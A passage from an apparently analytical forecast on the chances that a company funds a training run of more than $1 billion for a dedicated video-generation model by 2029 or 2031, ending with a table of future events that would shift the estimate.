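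Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, which leads Arena's video ratings, may already be such a model. It shares a name with Google's general models, but that doesn't establish whether Google trained language and video together from the start or connected a separate video generator to a language model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a weaker candidate because it operates other software to make the videos that DoNews describes.

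### A forecast and what would change it

There seems to be about a 10 percent chance that some company will complete a final training run costing more than $1 billion for a dedicated video model by the end of 2029, and about a 25 percent chance by the end of 2031. These figures are lower than the trend alone would suggest because the higher starting point is uncertain, current revenue doesn't cover such a run, and the richest companies can put video into a general model instead. Google, ByteDance and SpaceXAI are the most likely to do it because they have both the chips and a product that uses video.

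A general model with more than $1 billion of its training compute devoted to video is considerably more likely, perhaps 40 percent by the end of 2029 and 65 percent by the end of 2031, though outsiders might never be able to confirm it. All four probabilities are judgements, and they would be higher for anyone who thinks a single company is likely to jump ahead of the trend.

Some events over the next two years should make funding prospects clearer. DoNews reports that Kling plans to apply for a Hong Kong listing in early 2027. Kling's prospectus may reveal its R&D compute spending, as those of MiniMax and Z.ai did. Sand.ai's promised technical report could correct the lower starting point. The table's compute thresholds for December 2027 apply one year of 4.6-fold growth to each starting point.

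| Date | Event | Would raise the forecast | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Kling's listing application | R&D compute above $1 billion a year | R&D compute below $300 million a year |
| Spring 2027 | Kuaishou's results for 2026 | Kling's quarterly revenue above 1.2 billion yuan | Revenue still near 850 million yuan |
| June 2027 | Katzenberg and Peebles's start-up | At least $1 billion raised to train its own model | No funding, or only an adapted Sora |
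| December 2027 | Compute estimates for new video models | A credible estimate above 4.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | No credible estimate above 4.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| End of 2028 | Humain's cluster in Saudi Arabia | Luma trains a joint model there (general models only) | The cluster is late or Luma trains elsewhere |
| End of 2028 | Kling's forecast break-even | A profitable quarter before then | Continued losses and a smaller training budget |
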